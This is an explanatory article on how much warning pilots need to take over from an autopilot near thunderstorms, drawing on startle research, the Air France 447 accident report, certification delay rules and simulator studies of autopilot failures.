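# How Much Warning a Pilot Needs to Take Over from an Autopilot near a Storm

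## What a warning has to give a pilot time to do

An autopilot is a system that flies an aircraft along a path its crew has chosen. Early autopilots could hold only a heading and an altitude. According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, modern ones can handle everything from just after take-off to the landing. They usually work with the flight management system, a computer that holds the route, and the autothrottle, which sets engine power. On a long cruise, an airliner's two pilots therefore spend most of their time supervising. The pilot flying is responsible for the flight path, while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and checks the other pilot's actions.

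When the autopilot stops or is about to stop, a pilot may have to fly by hand. The warning time is the interval between the first alert and the moment the pilot must have control. It can be zero, a few seconds or several minutes. Near a thunderstorm, a crew with five minutes can study the weather radar, choose a route around the storm and fly it, but with only five seconds it will meet the storm whatever it does and has to keep the aircraft under control. How much warning is enough depends on what the pilot must do and how long a startled or confused person takes to do it.

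### Why autopilots disconnect, and what a storm can do

SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025) lists the common causes, some of them trivial, such as a pilot knocking the disconnect button. An autopilot can also disconnect when the units that supply its data on speed, altitude and attitude (the aircraft's angles of pitch and bank) fail, or when a limit is reached. On some aircraft it disconnects when the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, goes off. In a stall the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to get it back. Turbulence can easily produce some of the listed causes, although SKYbrary doesn't list turbulence itself. Gusts can reduce the airspeed towards the point where the stall warning goes off, and a pilot who grabs the controls and pushes against the autopilot may disconnect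 it.

According to SKYbrary, an autopilot disconnection "should not, by itself, create an emergency". Many airliners may legally depart with the autopilot out of service, and the usual procedure after a disconnection is to wait a few seconds and try to switch it back on. The danger comes from the crew not noticing the disconnection, or from whatever caused it. Near a storm the cause is a serious concern, because the ice or turbulence that disconnected the autopilot also makes the aircraft harder to fly by hand. The crew must also call air traffic control and get clearance to descend if they are above 29,000 feet in airspace where controllers use reduced vertical spacing, because an aircraft without an autopilot is not allowed to stay there.

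A weather cell is a single storm unit with its own updraughts and downdraughts, and it appears on radar as a patch of heavy precipitation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *Thunderstorms* (2013) puts the worst turbulence inside the cloud, where rising and sinking air meet, and warns that a severe storm can destroy an aircraft. Updraughts carry liquid water above the freezing level, where it freezes on hitting the airframe, very quickly between 0 and −15°C. Hailstones more than half an inch across can do significant damage in a few seconds, and a nearby lightning flash can blind a pilot for a moment. Rain can also be so heavy that the engines take in too much water and flame out, and the FAA knows of no procedure that fully removes this risk once the aircraft is in such rain.

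Hail can fall in clear air several miles from the storm, and turbulence can extend 20 miles from the edge of the radar echo. The FAA therefore advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from any heavy or extreme echo, and to fly between two of them only if they are at least 40 miles apart. In its pilots' manual, the FAA says severe turbulence can extend up to 20 miles from severe storms and about 10 miles from less severe ones.

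Pilots often come closer than that. *An Assessment of Time-Based Active Reminders* (Ahlstrom and Racine, 2020) reviews earlier studies of private flying. In one, 53% of the pilots failed to keep a safe distance from hazardous cells, and in another the average distance was 16.1 miles. Airline crews have better radar and more training, so these figures may not apply to them. But they suggest that part of the margin can be gone before any alert sounds.

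### The steps of a takeover

The pilot first has to notice that the autopilot has disconnected. A disconnection normally triggers an audible alert, but people miss alerts when they are busy. In December 1972, Eastern Airlines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 approaching Miami, crashed after its crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was descending.

An alert that the pilot does notice may startle them. Landman's (2019) Delft doctoral thesis, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, distinguishes startle from surprise, two words that pilots tend to use interchangeably. Startle is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Its first measurable signs come 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus. The eyes blink, the face and neck tense, and the person stops what they were doing. If the threat turns out to be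 real, stress builds, and attention shifts from plans to whatever is loudest or brightest. Landman cites research by Richard Thackray from the 1960s and 1970s in which pilots performed worse on a tracking task, a stand-in for continuous steering, for at least 30 seconds after a startling stimulus.

Surprise is slower than startle and involves thinking. Landman explains it with "frames", knowledge structures in memory that people use to recognize a situation, predict what should happen next and decide what to do. Surprise follows when events do not fit the frame in use, and it lasts until the person finds a new explanation. Lightning in a thunderstorm can startle a pilot without surprising them, and a pilot can be surprised but not startled when an automatic system quietly does something baffling. Inside Science noted in an article on Landman's work that a sudden autopilot disconnection can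 do both.

Surprise seems to be more common than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* cites a count of American incident reports from 1994 to 2013, in which 902 mentioned surprise and 134 mentioned startle. The ratio is only a rough guide because people use the words loosely.

The pilot then has to understand what is happening, which can take far longer than the shock. In Landman's model, a surprised pilot can dismiss the odd reading as a mistake and keep the old frame, add detail to the frame, or replace it with another. Replacing it, called "reframing", takes the most effort, and people put it off. Stress makes reframing harder because it reduces working memory and the ability to see how separate pieces of information fit together. Landman gives the example of a Boeing 737 crew near Brisbane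 in 2013 who had already dealt with one unwanted manoeuvre by the autopilot. When the aircraft later began to bank left, they blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was not engaged.

Researchers have not settled how much of the delay comes from startle and how much from surprise. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots each fly eight short flights in a motion simulator. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. They also rated their startle on a five-point scale. Each extra point went with a response about 49 milliseconds slower, and surprise had no separate effect.

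The lightning strike was the most startling event, but average responses after it were only 0.12 seconds slower than on the ground, about the same as in a normal take-off (0.13 seconds). After an engine failure, which the pilots had to correct by hand, responses were 0.46 seconds slower, and the disturbance lasted for the whole 28 seconds of measurement. So being startled probably doesn't always disrupt a pilot for Thackray's 30 seconds. The disturbance seems to last longer when the pilot also has an aircraft that is hard to control, although the flights differed in other ways too. The null result for surprise is somewhat uncertain, because Chen and colleagues suspect that their events were too simple to require much reframing.

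Once pilots understand the situation, they have to choose a response and carry it out, and stress affects these steps too. Landman writes that people under pressure prefer familiar and simple solutions, even when the evidence is against them. In a storm, the instinctive choice can be a bad one. The FAA advises pilots to hold a constant attitude and let the altitude vary, because fighting to hold a constant altitude greatly increases the stress on the aircraft.

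In Landman's model, perceiving, judging and acting form a cycle. Each action produces new information, and a pilot can act long before understanding anything. Takeover time therefore has to be distinguished from recovery time. Takeover time runs from the alert to the first deliberate control input, and recovery time runs from the alert to the point where the pilot understands the situation and has the aircraft under stable control. A pilot can take over very quickly and never recover. In Landman's reading of the 2004 crash of Flash Airlines Flight 604, the captain apparently believed that he was banking left when the aircraft had rolled to the right. When the first officer told him the aircraft was banking right, he sounded surprised and seemed to accept it, but then rolled further right. Not all the investigating parties agree on the cause of that accident. On Air France 447, too, strong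 control inputs immediately followed the autopilot's disconnection, but the crew never identified the stall.

Mica Endsley's model, from human-factors research, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. A pilot may see that the airspeed reading has dropped (the first level), work out that ice has blocked a sensor (the second) and expect other instruments that depend on that sensor to go wrong too (the third). The pilot needs little more than the first level to make a first control input, but needs the third to choose a route around a storm.

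A pilot's awareness when an alert sounds depends on the hours before it. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* describes control as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot flying by hand is in the loop, while one who supervises an autopilot and steps in now and then is "on the loop". A pilot who has stopped following what the aircraft is doing is out of the loop, and has to work out what is happening before making any sensible decision. Pilots can easily drift out of the loop. In 1948 the psychologist Mackworth asked radar operators to watch a rigged clock for errors over two hours, and their accuracy fell sharply after 30 minutes.

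A warning of several minutes helps mainly because the pilot can get over the surprise and work out what is happening, even slowly, while the autopilot is still flying. If the warning is only a few seconds, the pilot has to do most of this while flying the aircraft.

### Five minutes and five seconds at 480 knots

An airliner flying at 480 knots in still air covers 8 nautical miles a minute. If a small, stationary cell is dead ahead and the warning time ends when the aircraft reaches it, a five-minute warning comes 40 nautical miles from the cell and a five-second warning about 0.7 nautical miles from it.

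The pilot turns 30 degrees away at a bank angle of 25 degrees. The rate of turn is gravity times the tangent of the bank angle, divided by speed:

9.81 × 0.466 ÷ 247 metres per second ≈ 0.0185 radians per second, or about 1.06 degrees per second.

The turn therefore takes about 28 seconds and moves the aircraft roughly 1 nautical mile sideways. On the new heading, half of the aircraft's speed is sideways, because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, so it gains another 4 nautical miles of separation each minute. The table does not include the few seconds an airliner needs to roll into the bank.

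| Warning time | Delay before the turn | Sideways distance when the time is up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | none | 0.03 nautical miles (57 metres) |
| 1 minute | none | 3.1 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | none | 19.1 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 17.1 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 11.1 nautical miles |

In five seconds, a pilot who reacts instantly can move the aircraft sideways by about the wingspan of a large jet. In five minutes, a crew that reacts instantly can gain slightly less than the FAA's 20 miles of clearance, if these are nautical miles. Each minute the crew spends working out what is going on reduces that clearance by 4 nautical miles. Five minutes is therefore comfortable if the crew already has the weather picture, but tight if they have to build it.

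A crew that is short of time can turn further than 30 degrees, but even in a full 90-degree turn the aircraft travels another 7.2 nautical miles forward before it stops closing on the storm. That distance is the radius of the turn at this speed and bank, and it equals 54 seconds of straight flight. With less warning than that, the aircraft will draw level with the cell however far the pilot turns. At 480 knots, if the warning is shorter than two and a half minutes, the aircraft is already within the FAA's 20 miles when it comes.

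Real storm cells are wide, they move, and they can grow quickly. Airborne radar detects precipitation, not turbulence, and a strong cell can hide another behind it, so a crew may also need time to check that the route around the storm is clear.

### Minutes in the air, seconds on the road

Writers on automation often say that pilots have minutes to respond to a problem while drivers have seconds. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) writes that airline pilots can take minutes to work out what has gone wrong, but at cruising altitude they are five or six miles up and "have time." A driver may have a fraction of a second. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, similarly told Scientific American that airline pilots eight miles up usually have several minutes, along with checklists and each other's help, while a driver has one second when something appears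 in front of the car. Casner and Norman wrote a paper on the subject with Edwin Hutchins, so their opinions are not independent.

The claim describes an ordinary fault in cruise well, but it refers to the time before the aircraft could hit the ground from cruising height. Near a storm, the aircraft can reach the cell much sooner, and the crew can lose control even sooner. According to SKYbrary, a Boeing 777 met severe mountain-wave turbulence at about 35,000 feet in February 2023. A trainee first officer and a captain made conflicting pitch inputs, and the aircraft lost 8,000 feet in about a minute, at times descending at 17,100 feet per minute. The crew recovered, but at that peak rate the aircraft would have lost all 35,000 feet in just over two minutes.

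A pilot has no such reserve at lower altitudes. An airliner at 1,000 feet on its final approach, descending at a typical 700 feet a minute, is less than a minute and a half from the runway. The FAA tells pilots not to land or take off when a thunderstorm is approaching, because a sudden gust front at that height could make them lose control of the aircraft.

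## Air France 447, a handover with no warning

Air France Flight 447 was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disconnected on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. No alert came before the disconnection, so the warning time was zero, although the crew had been discussing the weather ahead on and off for half an hour.

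The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents. The BEA had both flight recorders, which search teams brought up from a depth of 3,900 metres in May 2011. Neither recorder stored the weather radar picture or the airspeed on the right-hand pilot's display, so the BEA had to infer some of what the pilots saw.

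### Ten minutes of preparing for turbulence

The route crossed the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator. At about 0:30 UTC, the airline's operations centre told the crew about storm activity on this stretch. The pilot flying was the less experienced of the two co-pilots, with 2,936 flying hours against the other's 6,547. He suggested several times that they climb out of the cloud, and the BEA noticed some anxiety in his insistence. The captain preferred to wait and see how rough the air became.

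At about 2:00 the second co-pilot came to relieve the captain. The pilot flying told him that they were in cloud, that more turbulence was likely and that they couldn't climb much for the moment. The captain listened, then left for his rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, without giving any instructions for crossing the storm zone. At 2:06 the pilot flying called the cabin crew and told them to expect a rougher ride in about two minutes. At 2:08 the second co-pilot, now the pilot monitoring, noticed that the weather radar was at its standard sensitivity, turned it up to maximum and suggested going left a little. The crew turned 12 degrees, slowed from Mach 0.82 to about 0.80 and switched on the engine de-icing.

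At 480 knots, two minutes on a heading 12 degrees off the route moves an aircraft only about 3.3 nautical miles sideways (16 × sin 12°). Other crews on the same route that night went further. A Lufthansa 747 about twenty minutes ahead of Flight 447 moved 10 nautical miles west, and an Iberia A340 twelve minutes behind it moved 30 east. Another Air France A330, 37 minutes behind, ended up 70 to 80 nautical miles off its route. With the radar turned up to maximum, its captain saw a squall line about 150 nautical miles long that looked milder at the standard setting. Still, the turbulence on Flight 447 stayed light, and the BEA found no good reason to fault how its crew managed the route.

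Nobody in the cockpit mentioned that ice crystals might block the airspeed sensors. An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air, and the A330 has three of them. When ice crystals block a probe, the measured pressure drops and so does the displayed speed, although the aircraft is flying as fast as before.

In November 2008, Air France had sent its A330 and A340 pilots a bulletin on six cases of unreliable airspeed readings. All six occurred at high altitude in turbulence, with numerous failure messages and in some cases a stall warning. The bulletin gave four general recommendations but did not repeat the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The BEA concluded that such information had not been enough to make crews see blocked probes as a risk in cruising flight.

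The pilots of Flight 447 had many minutes of general warning that danger was near, and they acted on it sensibly. But they had no specific warning of what was likely to fail or what to do about it.

### From the disconnection to the stall

The co-pilot's probe could have started to freeze no earlier than about 1.5 seconds before the autopilot disconnected. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, an alarm sounded and the pilot flying announced that he had the controls. The flight-control computers switched from "normal law", in which they prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to a form of "alternate law" without that protection. This also changed how the aircraft responded when the pilot moved the stick left or right.

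Within two seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, before either pilot had moved a stick, a gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right. The pilot flying responded with large left and right movements that kept the aircraft rocking, while also pulling the nose up abruptly. The nose-up input set off a stall warning about four seconds after the disconnection. His takeover time was therefore between two and four seconds.

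The first stall warning was brief and intermittent. The pilot monitoring asked what it was, and neither pilot did much about it. The aircraft had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees. About ten seconds after the disconnection, both pilots said at almost the same time that they had lost the speed readings. This first shared diagnosis was right, but neither of them called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

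Instead, the pilot monitoring began to read out messages from the ECAM, the A330's central display for failures. They indicated that the autothrust was off and the aircraft was in alternate law. Both resulted from the blocked probes, but none of the messages identified that cause. He then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb, which at one stage reached 7,000 feet per minute.

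An airliner at that altitude can climb so fast only by giving up speed. If thrust and drag cancel out, the speed after a climb of height *h* follows from the conservation of energy:

v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

An aircraft that starts at 480 knots (247 metres per second) and gains 3,000 feet (914 metres) slows to about 403 knots (207 metres per second). Flight 447 climbed about that far but lost more speed, because for part of the time its engines were giving less thrust than level flight required. Its indicated airspeed, which is lower than true airspeed in thin air, fell from about 275 knots to 185.

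Meanwhile, the original fault was clearing. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. After about 44 seconds, the nose had come down to just over 6 degrees above the horizon and the pilot flying had the roll under control. The angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was just under 5 degrees. The pilot monitoring had tried to help by switching his colleague's display to another source of airspeed data, but that source was still wrong, so the switch prolonged the false reading. He then started calling the captain.

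At 46 seconds the stall warning sounded again, this time continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft began to shake, reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. Once this second warning began, only lowering the nose and descending would have brought the aircraft back within its limits.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The angle of attack was over 40 degrees and the aircraft was losing about 10,000 feet a minute. The system was designed to treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and without valid readings the alarm went silent. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the alarm started again. Lowering the nose was correct,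 but it seemed to set off the warning, and at least twice he responded to the alarm by pulling up.

The captain had not seen how the trouble began. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had 2 minutes and 46 seconds before impact, and he did not identify the stall either. The BEA thought that by about 2:12, as the aircraft passed 31,500 feet, only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have saved it. None of the three pilots regained control, so the accident has no recovery time to measure.

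### Ordinary surprise and an unexplained climb

The BEA regarded the surprise as normal for any crew. Little happens in cruise, and pilots concentrate less than in busier phases of flight. The alarm sounded at night, while the pilots were occupied with avoiding turbulence and with the idea of climbing. The disconnection was far more noticeable than the drop in the speed readings, so the pilots knew that something was wrong before they knew what. The pilot flying was already uneasy, there was a smell of ozone that he did not seem to recognise, and ice crystals were hitting the aircraft noisily, so the alarm seemed to confirm his fears.

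The first pull on the stick is fairly easy to explain too. Just before the disconnection, the nose had dropped by about 2 degrees. The blocked probes also made the altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet, and the pilot may have wanted to regain that height. He was startled, untrained in flying by hand at high altitude, and using an unfamiliar control mode.

But he kept the nose up long after the first shock. The BEA found that he had adjusted his seat properly. It also checked the movements he had made when testing the controls in Rio, and found that he had not pulled the stick back by accident when moving it sideways. Several explanations remained, and the BEA did not choose between them. He may have been concentrating on the roll, the speed or the ECAM. He may have been carrying out, half consciously, his earlier plan to climb, or heading for clear sky at the edge of the cloud. Perhaps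 he was too overloaded to make sense of the situation while flying, or the turbulence hid the effects of his inputs from him.

Later, he may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The ECAM displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, and he could have mistaken the shaking for a sign of excessive speed. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times. When the continuous stall warning began, the crossbars indicated that the nose should go slightly up. An alarm for departing from the selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning, so the pilots may not have registered the word "stall".

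Investigators also simulated what the aircraft would have done if the pilot flying had left the controls alone. The simulation stops at 2:10:54, because after that the aircraft was outside the range for which test data exist. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. So for roughly the first 50 seconds, the pilot needed only to correct the roll gently. He could not have waited indefinitely, because the engines were running at 84% of their reference fan speed when the autothrust disconnected, and level flight needed 95%. In this control mode, an aircraft with too little thrust can slow down and stall even if the pilot doesn't pull the nose up.

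### Crews who lost their airspeed and survived

The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The cases came from five airlines, and four of them were from Air France. The autopilot disconnected by itself every time, and the crews had as little notice as the pilots of Flight 447. All thirteen crews kept the aircraft within its limits and later got the autopilot back.

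The pilots flying managed this by giving priority to the flight path, not by making better diagnoses. They held a cruise attitude or descended to gain some margin. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, one of them of 3,500 feet. Four of the crews failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and neither the recorded data nor the pilots' accounts gave any sign that anyone had applied the official procedure.

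Some of these crews faced harder conditions than the crew of Flight 447 did at first. One aircraft's speed reading was invalid continuously for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and the turbulence ranged from light to strong. On Flight 447, the worst-affected display was wrong for at most 61 seconds.

A second group of reports covers seventeen similar events, two of which were also among the thirteen. Crews found the failure hard to analyse, and some could not decide which procedure to use with so many warnings going off. They noticed the stall warning, but many thought it made no sense. It was therefore not unusual that the crew of Flight 447 did not respond strongly to the first warning, and the BEA expected other crews to behave in the same way.

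An earlier crew made almost the same control inputs. On 12 November 2003, a TAM A330 lost airspeed readings at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. Over the next four minutes it reached 13 degrees up. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew pushed the nose down hard, at one point hard enough that people on board would have been thrown upwards against their belts. Altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA saw the case as further evidence of what a startled crew can do. It also suggests that a violent first pull is survivable if the pilots push the nose down when the stall warning sounds.

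These cases show that a crew can survive a handover with no notice, and even a wrong diagnosis, if the pilots keep the nose near its cruise position until the readings return. They cannot show how often a crew with no warning would lose control, because the BEA could study only events for which airlines supplied data, and some recordings lacked important measurements.

### What a warning could have changed

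Suppose the crew had received a message five seconds before the disconnection that read only "storm ahead", which they had already known for half an hour. The pilot flying might have had his hand on the stick and been a little less startled by the alarm. But the message would have given him no reason to expect false speeds or a stall warning. It could also have made things worse by adding to his worry about turbulence, which the BEA suspected contributed to his preoccupation with the roll.

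If the same message had come five minutes ahead, at about 2:05, a crew that turned 30 degrees at once would have been about 19 nautical miles off its original track by 2:10. That detour is between the Lufthansa and Iberia crews' detours in size. The crew could also have called the captain back. He took a little under a minute to arrive after the first call that night, so he could have been there when the autopilot disconnected.

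However, the message would have had to make the pilots believe the storm was worse than they thought, for example by prompting them to turn up the radar three minutes earlier. Even that might not have kept them out of the ice crystals, because the crews in the thirteen earlier cases reported no significant radar returns on their chosen paths, only active areas nearby or below.

Suppose the message had been "airspeed may fail, hold this pitch and thrust". Five seconds is barely enough time to hear it, but the message would have given the pilot flying a pitch to hold before he first moved the controls, and a reason to distrust the falling speed and altitude readings. In Landman's terms, he would have had a frame that fitted the event before the surprise came. The simulation and the thirteen earlier cases both suggest that holding a steady pitch would have been enough, provided somebody also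 restored the thrust and kept the wings level.

Telling the pilots what to do matters more here than naming the fault. They recognised within about ten seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings, but this did not help them. Several earlier crews also recognised the problem and never used the procedure. A warning of only "airspeed may fail" might have saved those ten seconds but still left the pilot without a target pitch angle.

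In April 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the crash. The court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the acquittal and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. A lawyer for the families could not rule out another full trial if the Court of Cassation faults the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). That court appears not to have ruled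 as of early December 2026.

*Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris' list of the companies' failings, includes the lack of a specific message explaining the origin of the failure. The judges held that such a message in the first seconds of the failure would have allowed the crew to react as they needed to, even though it would have given no advance notice. They considered Airbus negligent for not providing one after the first incidents involving three probes.

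The BEA's evidence supports this in part. The flight-control computers had a check designed to detect several blocked probes, and it triggered at once, but the ECAM displayed only the consequences. The BEA counted the lack of a clear display among the factors behind the accident. A message about the cause might not have been enough, since the crew correctly identified the cause themselves and that was not enough. The message would probably have had a better chance of working if it had included a pitch and a thrust setting and had appeared before the pilot pulled the nose up to 11 degrees.

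With five minutes' specific notice, the pilots could have prepared almost everything. They could have found the table of pitch and thrust settings for level flight, agreed who would fly and who would deal with the messages, and been ready to switch off the flight director, as the procedure requires. They could also have reminded each other that a stall warning might sound and that they should take it seriously.

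The figures would have had to suit the phase of flight. The procedure called for an initial pitch of 5 degrees until the crew found the exact values in the table. The stall procedure for take-off used 12.5 degrees, and the BEA thought the pilot flying might have remembered this number and kept to it at 37,000 feet, where it was disastrous.

Nothing in the BEA's account suggests that an instrument on board could have given even five seconds' notice of the failure. The airspeed data gave a second and a half at most. In some of the earlier cases, the temperature reading began to rise before the airspeed readings went wrong, but the BEA does not say how long before. A longer specific warning would have had to come from the pilots. At 2:00, the pilot flying briefed his colleague on the turbulence and the cloud, and he could have added what they would do if the airspeed readings failed.

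## The seconds that certification rules and cockpit warnings allow

US and European rules do not generally require an autopilot to warn the crew before it disconnects. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) requires an audible alarm and a visual warning when it disconnects, because a pilot must then take control at once. The disconnection may disturb the aircraft only slightly in normal conditions and more in rarer ones, as long as the crew can correct the larger disturbance without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

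The rules do give a number of seconds for a different event, a malfunction while the autopilot is still flying. Under the US regulation, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, a malfunctioning autopilot may not overload an airliner or take it dangerously off its path, assuming the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time", which the FAA's guidance defines in seconds.

### How a test pilot applies the delay

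The testers insert a fault at whatever weight, speed and altitude make it most dangerous. In a "hardover", for example, the autopilot drives a control surface towards its limit at full speed. The testers then determine when a pilot who cannot see outside would recognise the need to act, either from the aircraft's motion or from an alert. This is normally at least one second after a hardover begins, and a manufacturer must justify assuming less.

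The test pilot then waits three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, and one second in manoeuvring flight and on approach, where the FAA expects pilots to be watching more closely. Below about 80 feet there is no wait. After that, the pilot must be able to return the aircraft to a normal attitude by hand, without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force on the controls.

If a hardover rolls the aircraft at a constant rate, its bank angle when the pilot acts is the roll rate multiplied by the recognition and waiting times together:

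15 degrees per second × (1 + 3) seconds = 60 degrees.

At a roll rate of 5 degrees per second, the bank would be only 20 degrees. The delay is therefore a test of how long a faulty autopilot can safely fly the aircraft before the pilot intervenes.

The three-second figure predates the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965), which gives it as the accepted value from earlier certification programmes. Testers had been measuring the delay from when an accelerometer or other instrument detected the aircraft's response. Pilots in service have no such equipment, so the FAA decided to measure it from when the pilot recognises the fault. The FAA considered the delays reasonable because airline procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times.

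For approach tests, the 1965 guidance also said that nobody should tell the pilot when a fault was coming. But the pilot could know the purpose of the flight, and someone who expects a fault sometime in the next hour is better prepared than a crew on an ordinary flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same delays today, in guidance published alongside its *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*.

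### Two simulator studies of failing autopilots

Little evidence supports the three-second delay. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, quote two writers on autopilot litigation who in 1983 found no studies supporting either delay. FAA staff suggested that the figures came from a 1960s study of airline pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Beringer and Harris, who worked at the FAA's medical research institute, tested the delays on private and professional pilots flying a simulated Piper Malibu, a single-engined light aircraft.

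Their first study had 29 pilots and the second had 24, some of whom had also taken part in the first. The researchers told pilots in the first study that it was about routine autopilot use. Each pilot flew a route on instruments, and the autopilot or something connected to it failed four times. In the first study, the failures came 13 to 15 minutes apart. The times below are measured from the start of each failure, so the matching figure is the four seconds of recognition and waiting combined.

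| Failure | Timed until | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast roll, 12–15 degrees per second | First response | 3.2 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Moderate roll, 6 degrees per second | Autopilot off | 16.5 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Trim running nose-up | First action | 10.5 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Trim running nose-down | First action | 12.2 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Slow nose-down drift | First response | 16.6 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
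| Failed attitude indicator | General problem recognised | 48.8 seconds | 34.8 seconds |

The four seconds match pilots' response times only for the fast roll, and even there the slowest pilot took 4.9 seconds. A violent failure is easy to notice. Pilots often took several times as long to respond to gentler faults, although these also leave more time before the aircraft is in danger.

Some of the delay came from the pilots' choice of strategy. In the moderate roll, 18 pilots disconnected the autopilot without fighting it first, after 5.9 seconds on average. Another ten first steered against it or overpowered it, and took an average of 26.3 seconds to disconnect it. Inexperience doesn't explain this. In the slow-roll failure, the pilots who fought the autopilot reported nearly twice as much recent instruction and simulated instrument flying as those who disconnected it at once. Some aviation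 organisations preferred their pilots to work with a mildly faulty autopilot, and an owner who watched the fault develop could describe it to a technician and save money on the repair.

The trim failures caused the most trouble. Trim holds the nose in place so the pilot does not have to push or pull constantly. When the trim motor ran away nose-down, the autopilot at first held the nose up with the elevator, which hid the fault. Disconnecting the autopilot removed this correction but did not fix the trim. The pilot had to hold down the disconnect button and then pull a circuit breaker. Pilots took a median of 6.1 seconds to act and 16.1 seconds to pull the breaker.

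Most of the 24 pilots in the second study had a short takeover time, but 13 of them (54%) had no recovery time because they never regained control. The researchers froze the simulator when the aircraft was descending fast within 100 feet of the ground or had exceeded its speed limit. In one climb, the nose went from 2.6 degrees above the horizon to 18.3 degrees below it within 6.7 seconds. In the first study, where the trim ran nose-up, the researchers had to rescue only one of the 29 pilots.

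An alarm made no visible difference in the second study, in which half of the pilots heard a tone when the trim ran away. Seven of the losses happened with the tone and six without it, though the groups were too small for a statistical test. In the first study, two pilots never heard the tone, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing.

These results probably overstate the danger for airline crews. The pilots flew alone and could not feel a roll begin, because the simulator did not move. The simulated autopilot also kept flying when the trim ran away, whereas the real one it was based on would have disconnected itself. Still, the experiment fairly tests what a pilot does when the autopilot masks a fault and then hands over an aircraft that is badly out of trim.

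The studies also cast some doubt on the shorter delay for approaches. In the first, pilots who had the trim failure on approach responded no faster on average than those who had it in a climb. Beringer and Harris recommended longer delays for subtle failures but considered the existing delays adequate for violent failures with a simple remedy.

When the attitude indicator failed, pilots levelled the wings after about 22 seconds on average, long before they had worked out what was wrong. A faint horizon between the simulated cloud layers helped them, but a pilot inside a storm cloud would not see one.

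### Faults that the autopilot hides

The three-second wait begins only when the pilot has recognised a problem, which can take more than a minute with ice. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025), van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues had 20 professional pilots fly a simulated twin-engined Piper Seneca at Delft University of Technology. Each pilot faced a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The pilots talked aloud, so the researchers could time their first mention of a problem.

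The ice made the elevator less effective, and the nose slowly rose. When engaged, the autopilot moved the control column steadily forward to hold the nose down. The column reached its limit after 92 seconds, and the aircraft then stalled if the pilot had done nothing. Pilots noticed the problem after an average of 77.7 seconds with the autopilot on and 69.8 seconds when flying by hand, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). With the autopilot on, however, eight of the 20 noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall, compared with two of the 20 in manual flight.

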